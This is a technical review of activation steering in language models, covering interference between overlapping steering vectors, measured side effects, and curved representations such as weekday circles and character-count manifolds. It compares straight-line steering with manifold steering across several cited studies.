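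If two steering vectors overlap, the result depends on which trait is set first. Suppose we start at (0, 0) and want the projections on the vectors u₁ and u₂ above to both be 1. Setting the projection on u₁ first and then the one on u₂ leads to (1.24, 0.32). The opposite order leads to (1, 0.8). In both cases, the second step changes the projection we set first from 1 to 1.24.

Ogasawara and colleagues solve this by replacing the projections with readouts like f₁ and f₂. If the matrix U has k linearly independent steering vectors as its columns, the readouts are

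z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀx.

They prove that an edit can set these k coordinates to any values, that changing one leaves the others unchanged, and that the order of the edits does not affect the result. The part of the activation orthogonal to all the steering vectors also stays the same. In the example, setting both coordinates to 1 gives (1.6, 0.8) in either order.

Although they call the method orthogonalization, the edit still moves the activation along the original, overlapping vectors:

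x′ = x + (z₁′ − z₁)u₁ + … + (z_k′ − z_k)u_k.

Only the distances change, so the theorem guarantees independent effects within the edited layer but does not cover later layers. The paper suggests that an edit confined to k of the d dimensions should have little effect on the rest of the representation. This is weak reassurance, since steering works by exploiting the fact that a change in one dimension can considerably alter a model's behaviour.

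The main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat and multiple-choice questions about traits such as a desire for power or wealth. A trait's score is the average logit of the answer that shows the trait minus that of the answer that does not. Interference is the standard deviation of one trait's score when that trait's steering strength is fixed and another's varies. For trait pairs whose vectors had cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, average interference was 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the new method. The new method reduced interference substantially, but left it far above the zero that the theorem guarantees for the coordinates.

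The results for wealth-seeking show how little the angle may matter.

| Second trait | Cosine with wealth | Interference, ordinary steering | Interference, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The vectors for wealth and short-term rewards are almost exactly orthogonal, yet under ordinary steering they interfere about three quarters as much as those for wealth and power. Some of this interference may be general damage from strong steering, because the tests went up to twice the calibrated strength. For this pair, parameterized steering reduced interference just as well without orthogonalization (to between 0.21 and 0.23), so the improvement came from setting the projection, not from removing the overlap.

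Results on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, were mixed. The researchers measured how far steering could move one trait's score while they held a second trait at a low or high setting. Compared with ordinary steering, the new method increased this range from 0.54 to 0.69 at the low setting but reduced it from 0.62 to 0.38 at the high setting.

In another test, the researchers tried to make Llama 2 warm but not sycophantic, as one might want in a psychotherapy chatbot. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the sycophantic or the warm answer.

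| Intervention | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary steering | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, new method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth, whereas increasing warmth hardly affected sycophancy. The new method recovered some of the warmth but left it well below its original level. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some of their examples mixed the two traits, and few were warm without being sycophantic. The very warm answers were also longer than the very cold ones for 79.5 per cent of prompts, so the warmth vector may partly represent length, in which case even exact control of it would not control warmth alone.

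### Overlap as an explanation of unpredictable steering

A steering vector may succeed on one prompt and fail on another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* attributes this to overlap between concepts. For a given prompt, let v be the difference between the activation for an answer that expresses the target concept and the activation for the original answer. Under the hypothesis, v is a weighted sum of many concept directions, which need not be orthogonal.

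Each concept's contribution has a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. The contributions add up to v, so their perpendicular parts cancel. But a steering vector is usually an average over many prompts and does not point exactly along v for a new prompt. Its perpendicular part may favour the target concept, which then appears at a lower steering strength, or it may favour competing concepts and delay or suppress the target. The paper pictures this as a cylinder with v as its axis and favourable and unfavourable sectors around it.

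We can calculate the length of the sideways part from v and the steering vector. Whether the sideways part is favourable depends on which concepts make up v, and we cannot determine this from v alone if there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, suppose concepts A, B and C have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If v is (0.6, 0.8), it could be one unit of C, or 0.6 units of A plus 0.8 units of B.

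The experiments covered 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers mapped the cylinder for a prompt by optimizing steering vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a target answer. They took the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane around it. In Gemma-2B, the average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 around it, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for random directions. So the sector matters, but much less than the position along the axis.

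Another experiment removed the sideways part of the steering vector. As predicted, the target concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text stayed coherent up to higher strengths. But removing this part also shortens the vector, which could cause both effects by itself.

The paper also compares prompts with similar difference vectors. If v determined the favourable sector, such prompts should need similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This fits the hypothesis, but noisy measurements or curved representations could produce the same result. The paper describes the hypothesis as a conceptual framework rather than a directly verifiable property of models.

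### Side effects in practice

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate also work as separate controls. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features were informative about only one of the four concepts.

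The researchers then set the best feature for each concept value, such as positive sentiment, to five times its maximum activation and used probes at the final layer to measure the effects on all the concepts. They defined selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the sum of the effects on the values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and its training data. Each feature had seven to nine off-target values, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average off-target effect was about half as large as the intended effect.

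Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Like the steering vectors in the linear example, the features did not interact, but they were not selective either. Additive effects are therefore not evidence of separate control. The exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use, because the sentences came from an artificial grammar and the researchers measured probe readings rather than generated text.

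Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured generated text on a larger scale. They steered each of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours, and a language model rated the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. The prompts covered six contexts, including coding, emotional support and borderline harmful requests.

Steering each behaviour produced about 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects, or 33 to 50 per cent of those possible. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. One trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the effects.

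Some of these side effects are unavoidable because the behaviours themselves are not independent. An answer can hardly become both much more concise and much more detailed. However, the same pattern explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in unsteered answers, and similarity between the behaviours' written definitions barely predicted the side effects. Overlapping definitions are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

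The side effects were often asymmetric. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. It explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternative similarity measures explained 23 per cent. Whitening improved the predictions for the Gemma models but not for Qwen2.5-7B, so no single inner product was best for all three models.

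A low cosine with the direction for refusing requests did not predict a smaller effect on refusals either. Ong and colleagues also cite a study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in which orthogonalizing the steering vectors did not eliminate interference.

Ong and colleagues obtained better predictions by using a steering vector v for the steered behaviour and a probe r, trained at a later layer, for the behaviour it might affect. They estimated a linear map W from the steered layer to the later one, using only unsteered text, and calculated the predicted effect as r·(Wv). Among the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was correct in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, so the predictions can suggest which behaviours to check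 but cannot replace the measurements.

### What a test of separate control must measure

No study above covers everything that the definition of separate control requires.

| Study | Intended effect | Off-target effects | Contexts | Combined interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogasawara and colleagues | trait scores | mainly the other steered trait | mostly multiple-choice questions | yes |
| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* | whether the concept appears | only loss of coherence | individual prompts | no |
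| Mueller and colleagues | probe readings | three other concepts | one artificial grammar | yes |
| Ong and colleagues | rated behaviour | 66 other behaviours | six contexts, pooled | no |

An intervention that does nothing has no side effects, so the side effects of two methods can be compared fairly only after adjusting their strengths until both change the target by the same amount.

Researchers testing for off-target effects should choose the behaviours in advance and state the smallest effect they could have detected. In the study by Ong and colleagues, this was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so a non-significant result does not rule out smaller changes. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control because they show how much any disturbance of that size would alter the output.

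Testing a vector in several contexts can reveal opposite effects that an average would hide. A vector that makes a model more cautious about medical questions and less cautious about legal ones could have an average effect of zero, so the spread across prompts is as important as the mean. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, describe earlier experiments in which many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength, and some vectors had the opposite of their intended effect.

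Combined interventions test whether one variable stays at its setting while another changes. If warmth and length are separate controls, the same warmth setting should produce equally warm answers whether length is set to short or long, and whichever variable is set first. Researchers need to test a grid of joint settings, because two vectors that each work alone may together push the activation outside the range in which the network works normally.

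## Curved coordinates and why one fixed direction can fail

A steering vector adds the same displacement to every activation, whatever the variable's current value. This works only if the network stores the variable in a suitable shape. Suppose a network represents a quantity t, such as a temperature, by the activation x(t). As t varies, x(t) traces a curve, or one-dimensional manifold, with t as the coordinate. The tangent x′(t) is the local direction at a point on the curve, in which the activation moves when t increases slightly. A variable with two parts, such as latitude and longitude, traces a surface, or two-dimensional manifold.

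### When one vector is enough

Suppose we want to raise t by any amount s by adding sv to x(t), where v is a fixed vector. This requires x(t + s) = x(t) + sv for every t and s. Subtracting x(t), dividing by s and letting s go to zero gives x′(t) = v. The local direction is therefore the same everywhere, so the curve is a straight line.

A fixed vector can work for one step size without working for others. If years lie along a helix that makes one turn every ten years, adding the vector that spans one full turn along the helix's axis moves every year's point forward by exactly ten years. But adding half of that vector doesn't move any point forward by five years, because the result lies off the helix.

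A fixed direction can read a variable correctly along a whole curve but fail to set it. Suppose a network represents t by the activation x(t) = (t, t²), so the curve's local direction, (1, 2t), changes with t. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads t exactly at every point. Adding (1, 0) at t = 2 changes the activation from (2, 4) to (3, 4), and the probe reads 3, as intended. However, the network normally represents 3 by (3, 9), so any later step that uses the second entry still receives the value for t = 2.

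### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so Monday and Friday are 154.3 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Friday is cos(154.3°/2) = 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days to it are Saturday and Sunday, both 0.81 away, which is almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87). Adding half of the Monday-to-Friday vector to Monday therefore gives a point that isn't close to any day.

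A full step also fails if it starts from the wrong day. The table shows the result of adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to each of the seven days.

| Starting day | Intended day | Nearest day after the step | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | Wednesday | 1.58 |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday | 1.86 |
| Thursday | Friday | Thursday | 1.76 |
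| Friday | Saturday | Thursday | 1.32 |
| Saturday | Sunday | Friday | 0.63 |
| Sunday | Monday | Monday | 0.25 |

The vector moves the activation back by a day from Friday and Saturday. No other vector v could advance all seven days by one, because seven steps lead back to the start, so 7v would have to be zero.

### Rotations as controls

A rotation by 51.4 degrees about the circle's centre c does advance every day:

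x′ = c + R(x − c),

where R is the rotation matrix. The rule is the same for all days, although the displacement it produces is different for each. In a network with thousands of dimensions, R would turn only the plane of the circle and leave everything orthogonal to it unchanged.

To use this rule, we need to know the plane and the centre, and the centre is harder to find. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the ring. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced the scatter of activations for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii.

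These figures imply a typical shift of about 0.6 radii, so a rotation about the average centre would miss its target by about 0.5 radii. Adding the difference between two days' average activations avoids this error because the shift cancels out, but it requires knowing which day the activation currently represents.

Rotations also allow separate control of several variables. Suppose the month lies on another circle, in a plane orthogonal to the weekday plane, so that the activation is (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b), where a is the angle for the weekday and b the angle for the month. Rotating the first two entries changes the weekday but not the month. Rotating the last two does the reverse, and the order of the two rotations makes no difference. Each variable can therefore be controlled separately, although no fixed vector can advance either of them. Two variables that each lie along a straight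 line can still interfere with each other in later layers, so straightness does not guarantee separate control.

### Speed and heading

The local directions for two variables can be orthogonal at every point without giving a fixed direction for controlling each variable. Suppose a network stores a ball's velocity as (v cos θ, v sin θ), where v is the speed and θ is the heading. The local direction for speed is (cos θ, sin θ), and the local direction for heading is (−v sin θ, v cos θ). Their dot product is zero everywhere.

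If a ball is moving right at speed 1, adding (1, 0) to its velocity gives (2, 0), which doubles the speed and keeps the heading. If the ball is moving up at the same speed, adding (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which turns it by 45 degrees and raises its speed only to about 1.41. A ball moving left at that speed stops. Multiplying the velocity by a number would change the speed at any heading, and rotating it would change the heading at any speed, but the vector that each operation adds depends on the current velocity.

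The vector (1, 0) still works as a control for the horizontal part of the velocity, because the horizontal and vertical parts are straight coordinates of the same plane. Whether one fixed direction can control speed also depends on how the network stores velocity. If the network stored (v, cos θ, sin θ), adding (1, 0, 0) would raise the speed at every heading. The video models in which speed becomes readable before direction probably store speed at least partly this way.

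### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gave an early definition of a representation that can't be broken down into single directions. It calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The points of a unit circle meet this definition. The circle's two axes are orthogonal, but if a point's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0. The two coordinates therefore describe a single variable together and can't serve as separate controls.

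Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. They found circular arrangements of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions that require counting forward in days or months. The circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense that each concept has a single direction.

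Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's representation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with the 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. They also found that 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Moving an activation in that outside direction changed the model's predicted hour, while moving it around the circle hardly did.

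As a sentence became less definite about whether a flight leaves on Monday or Tuesday, the activation mostly moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. The weekday circle thus looks more like seven separate states than a continuous coordinate, and a local direction halfway between two days may have no meaning in the model. The argument against a fixed vector still holds, because it uses only the seven points. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete to begin with, and that a concept such as colour might behave differently.

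### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a variable with many more values. When text has a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where each line breaks, although it receives only tokens, not the layout. To do this, it has to track the number of characters since the last line break.

After an early layer, a linear probe could predict this count with an R² of 0.985, which would mean a typical error of about five characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. When the researchers averaged the activations for each of the 150 counts, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. As with the probe on the curve (t, t²), this one works because position along one direction increases steadily with the count, while the curve bends in other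 directions.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve is useful here because it can keep all the vectors about equally long and still leave enough space between neighbouring counts. On a straight line, the model could keep 150 counts distinguishable only by using very long vectors for the highest ones.

The other reason is that curves help the model detect when a line is about to end, which requires comparing the current count with the line width. Certain attention heads in the model rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product between the two is then largest just before the end of the line. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the dot product would multiply them, so it would grow steadily with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

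Near the output, the same model represents two curved variables, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word, in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Removing the subspace for the character count in an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. This is evidence that the subspace is specific to predicting line breaks.

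### Unequal steps

Even on a curve whose shape we know, equal steps need not mean equal changes. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe a concept as a set of values with a distance d between them. They assume that the vectors have length 1 and that the cosine between nearby values depends only on their distance, as some function g(d²). Two such vectors are then

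√(2 − 2g(d²)) ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

apart when d is small. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even though straight-line distance is not.

In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but the gaps between recent years are larger. Modell and colleagues got a much better fit by measuring years on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1901, so a vector with the right length for a one-year step at one end of the century would have the wrong length at the other, even if the curve were straight. The researchers chose this scale after a simpler one had failed, so the fit is not an independent test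 of it.

### Why text produces circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain these shapes with the co-occurrence measure M that Nava and Wyart applied to trees of concepts. They mainly assume that M depends only on the distance in time or space between the things two words name. For example, April and June should occur together as often, relative to chance, as July and September. The matrix of these values then stays the same if we shift every month by one. Karkada and colleagues prove that the axes of the resulting word vectors are sine and cosine waves.

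For example, suppose that M is 1 for a day of the week with itself and halves with each day of separation, giving 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Apart from a component that all seven days share, the axes come in three pairs.

| Waves per week | Eigenvalue of each axis | Share of the variation between days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 60.6% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 22.7% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 16.7% |

The pair with one wave per week places the days on a circle, and the faster waves bend this circle out of its plane. Modell and colleagues saw this bending in Mistral 7B, where weekdays and months look circular from above but rise and fall in a third dimension.

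A rotation can still move every day to the next, but it has to turn the three planes by 51.4, 102.9 and 154.3 degrees. Rotating only the main circle would leave the faster waves, which account for 39.4 per cent of the variation, at their values for the old day.

For a quantity with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with similar ripples. For places, the leading axes vary slowly across the map, and Karkada and colleagues found this pattern for the 48 contiguous US states in word vectors and in a language model. The theory also explains why linear probes can read coordinates from curved representations, because a probe can add up waves of increasing frequency until their sum approximates a straight line. For a cyclic quantity with many evenly spaced values, the slowest wave alone leaves 39 per cent of the coordinate's variance unexplained, while the ten slowest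 together leave 6 per cent.

The months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics. They left out "May" because it has other meanings. Seasonal words such as "ski" supply the missing information because they occur more often with some months than with others. Number words, which have no season, could not replace them.

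Strictly speaking, the theory applies only to word vectors, and Karkada and colleagues say it does not explain how a language model uses context to determine the meaning of a word such as "May". As with hierarchies, a circle that follows from word statistics is not by itself evidence that a model uses it in its computation.

### Straight directions on a curved shape

Sparse autoencoders describe each activation using a few directions with nonnegative weights. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* distinguishes three ways these directions can cover a curve.

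| Name | How the directions cover the curve | Possible result for a circle of weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering | each point has its own direction | one direction per day |
| Compact capture | a small shared group describes every point | a few directions that span the plane |
| Dilution | many directions cover overlapping regions of different sizes | some directions for single days, others for the weekend or the start of the week |

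Compact capture comes closest to a set of coordinates. But because weights cannot be negative, two perpendicular directions can reach only a quarter of a circle centered on the origin, and covering the whole circle takes at least three directions.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using artificial activations that combined known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoder was best at capturing the shapes compactly when it used about four directions per activation. Using fewer shattered the shapes, and using more diluted them.

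They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstruction kept improving as they added directions, well beyond the number of dimensions that each shape occupies, which indicates dilution. When the concept was the calendar year, some directions responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

Labels for single directions can fail to show what the directions have in common. Goodfire lists 23 directions that together describe a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The automatically generated labels for these directions refer to things such as words beginning with "Port", the word "Corporate" and triangles in geometry, but none refers to rhyme.

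Dilution and shattering also cause problems for steering. Suppose an autoencoder has one direction for each day on the circle. Adding the Friday direction at full strength to a Monday activation gives a point 0.45 of the radius from the centre, halfway between Saturday and Sunday in angle. To reach Friday, we also have to remove the Monday direction. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single directions is often ineffective partly because each direction fits only one part of the curve.

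The angle between two directions does not reliably show whether they belong together. Two directions can be orthogonal even when they span the plane of one circle or cover distant parts of the same curve. When Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping directions for colours, weekdays and temperatures, cosine similarity did not separate the three concepts, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find circular representations. Statistics on which directions are active together worked better. The comparison used only three directions per concept, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a full dictionary.

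An alternative is to look for subspaces from the start. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, replaces single directions with blocks of directions that become active together. In the vision model DINOv3, each block could use up to 16 dimensions, but most effectively used two to four. This suggests that most visual concepts have more than one dimension, though a block could also combine several simple concepts that often appear together.

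In InceptionV1, an older image network, a single block represented the orientation of curved lines, which neurons and sparse autoencoder features had split into many separate detectors. The block contained one wave that repeats every 360 degrees and others that repeat more often, including one that peaks at both 0 and 180 degrees. Rotating a curved line would therefore turn these components at different rates, as in the weekday example, and no single direction in the block would control orientation.

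## Steering along curves compared with steering along lines

If a network stores a variable along a curve, an intervention can follow the curve instead of cutting across it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for doing this and compares it with steering along straight lines.

### From average activations to a curve

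Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and short addition questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The procedure, which they call manifold steering, has five steps:

1. Run the model on all the questions, record the activation at the last token in a late layer, and group the activations by the correct answer.
2. Keep only the 64 dimensions along which the activations vary most, and average each group. For weekdays this gives seven points.
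3. Fit a smooth curve through all the points. It closes on itself for weekdays and months, and has two ends for letters and ages.
4. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, choose 50 points along the curve between the two averages. For each point, overwrite the activation's 64 components, leave the rest unchanged, and let the model finish its computation.
5. Compare the resulting probabilities with natural ones. The model's average unsteered probabilities for each answer also lie along a curve, so the comparison uses the nearest point on that second curve.

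The distance in the last step is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the steered output and q the nearest natural one. It is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the total over the 50 points.

| Variable | Number of values | Distance, straight path | Distance, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 12 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 24 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 91 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

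Outputs on the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones. On that path, probability moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in order. On the straight path, it often jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. But for weekdays, the total distance of 0.93 is only about 0.02 per point, so the output probably looks natural for most of the straight path and unnatural mainly around the jump.

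Distance along the curve also predicted how much the output would change. For ages, its correlation with distance along the curve of outputs was 0.999, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance. For weekdays, the figures were 0.99 and 0.89.

In a second experiment, an optimizer started from a straight line and searched for activations that would produce a chosen path of natural outputs. The activation path it found was closer to the fitted curve than the straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. Because the optimizer used only the outputs, this is good evidence that the model's output depends on position along the curve.

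The comparison in the table is less controlled. On the straight path, the researchers replaced the entire activation with a mixture of two averages, which erased whatever else the model had stored about the prompt. On the curved path, they replaced only 64 components. Some of the difference in results may come from how much they replaced rather than from the shape of the path.

Both paths also end at the average for the target day, so a straight line is enough to change Tuesday into Friday. The curve matters for stopping in between, but it is doubtful that the points between two weekdays have any meaning in the model. Ages are a better case because they have many ordered values. A harder test would be to fit the curve without some of the ages and then steer to the missing ones.

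### Two coordinates on one surface

To test whether two parts of a variable can be controlled separately, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned an arbitrary word to each square of a 5 × 5 grid. They gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. From such a prompt, the model learns which words can follow each other, and its activations take on the shape of the grid. The researchers fitted a curved surface through the average activations for the squares, using each square's row and column as coordinates.

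Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the output through the grid in that direction and kept it in the same row or column. Steering along a straight line again made the output jump from the start to the end. A 9 × 9 cylinder, where one coordinate is cyclic, gave similar results. The paper shows this in plots but gives no number for how far the other coordinate drifted.

Part of this success follows from how the surface is built. It passes through the average activation for every square, so a path up a column passes through the averages for that column's squares. If the activation at this layer determines the output, the model will name the neighbours of those squares. The experiment confirms this and shows that points between the averages also produce sensible outputs. But it relies on the researchers' knowledge of the grid, and it measures only the two coordinates that define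 the surface.

Another experiment combined the day of the week with the model's confidence. Llama 3.1 70B became less certain of the answer with larger additions, up to 20 days, and the averages formed a series of rings, one for each range of additions. Moving around any of the first three rings still changed the day in the right order, but the probabilities were more spread out on the rings for larger additions. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that uncertainty moves a weekday's activation towards the centre of the ring.

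### A car on a hill

The same paper applies the method to a small world model of Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car must build momentum to escape from a valley. The network predicts the next image from an image and an action. Its encoder turns each image into 64 numbers. Linear probes recovered the car's position (R² of about 0.95) and velocity (R² of about 0.90) from these numbers.

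The researchers averaged the encoder's activations within each of about 100 ranges of position and fitted a curve to the averages. They then moved from position −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps, once along the curve and once along a straight line, and decoded each activation into an image. The car moved smoothly up the hill along the curve, but along the straight line it became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, and then jumped to the end.

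These images are the main evidence. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. However, the "output" here is not a prediction of the network. The researchers calculated a probability for each position from the distance between the encoder's activation and points on the fitted curve:

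P(position b) ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5),

where v is the activation and μ_b the point for position b. Both sides of the comparison therefore come from the same activations, and a close match is no surprise.

The low figure for straight lines provides some information about the encoder. The curve almost closes on itself because the activations for the wall at one end of the valley and the goal at the other are close together, so a short straight step could take the car from one end to the other. But the experiment compared only position and did not test whether steering leaves velocity unchanged, as a separate control would have to.

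### Moving a mean without widening the spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) measured a side effect directly in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a given mean and standard deviation. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next number form a distribution that can be compared with the true one. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely.

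The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In a plot of the main components of the activations, each series traced a smooth curve, and the two curves were roughly orthogonal. Judging by the angles alone, the mean and standard deviation look like separate variables.

They then tried to raise the mean from 300 to 500. The standard vector for this is half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300:

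x′ = x + ½(x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀).

Steering along a straight line shifted the mean, but by the time the mean reached 500, the spread was much larger than 100. Steering along a curve through the averages for 300, 350, 400 and so on kept the spread close to 100.

Adding the difference between two of a probe's weight vectors also changed the spread. The researchers trained this probe to classify the nine means, and its weight vectors turned gradually from one mean to the next. A probe that separated 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs further along. Steering along these changing weight vectors kept the spread roughly constant, but only between about 300 and 500.

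The example shows that a fixed vector can fail even when two variables follow orthogonal curves. A straight move can still work, since the vector x̄₅₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀ would take an average activation for 300 to the average for 500, where the spread is right. The failure comes from assuming that half the vector from 300 to 700 is the vector from 300 to 500.

The model also produces wide distributions without steering when it is uncertain. In another experiment, the mean of the listed numbers switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's distribution adapted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Straight steering did not control mean and spread separately, but its output may still resemble this natural uncertainty.

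### Two kinds of halfway

The widening is surprising in theory. At the last layer, averaging two activations averages their logits, so the probability of each number becomes proportional to the square root of P₃₀₀ × P₇₀₀ (leaving aside the rescaling before the output). For two exact normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100, the result is

exp(−[(y − 300)² + (y − 700)²] / (4 × 100²)) ∝ exp(−(y − 500)² / (2 × 100²)),

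which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. Exact normal distributions with equal spreads would lie on a straight line, and half the vector would work perfectly. The rescaling would, if anything, make the result narrower.

The model's distributions must therefore differ from exact normal distributions, but a small difference is enough. Suppose the model spreads 1 per cent of its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999.

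| Move | Background | Standard deviation at the ends | Standard deviation halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 700 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 300 to 700 | 1% | 106 | about 190 |
| 450 to 550 | 1% | 104 | 106 |

The background hardly affects either end of the move, but it matters halfway because the square root of a product depends strongly on small probabilities. This is only a possible explanation, since the model's real tails may have a different shape. But it shows how parts of the distribution that almost never affect the output can cause a side effect, and why short moves largely avoid it.

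*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, by Park and colleagues, explains why "halfway" is ambiguous. We can describe an output either by its activation or by the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors, and a straight line in one description is usually curved in the other. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" 89 per cent, "Berlin" 1 per cent and "the" 10 per cent, and another gives the same figures with the cities swapped. Halfway between the activations, each city has 33 per cent and "the" has 35 per cent. Halfway between the averages, each city has 45 per cent and "the" still has 10 per cent.

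The first kind of midpoint favours outputs that both prompts allow, and the second mixes the two. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. An image model strongly favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog at the midpoint between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog".

Neither description is best for every purpose. For the number lists, an equal mixture of N(300, 100) and N(700, 100) would have two peaks and a standard deviation of 224, so steering along the line through the averages would widen the spread even without any background.

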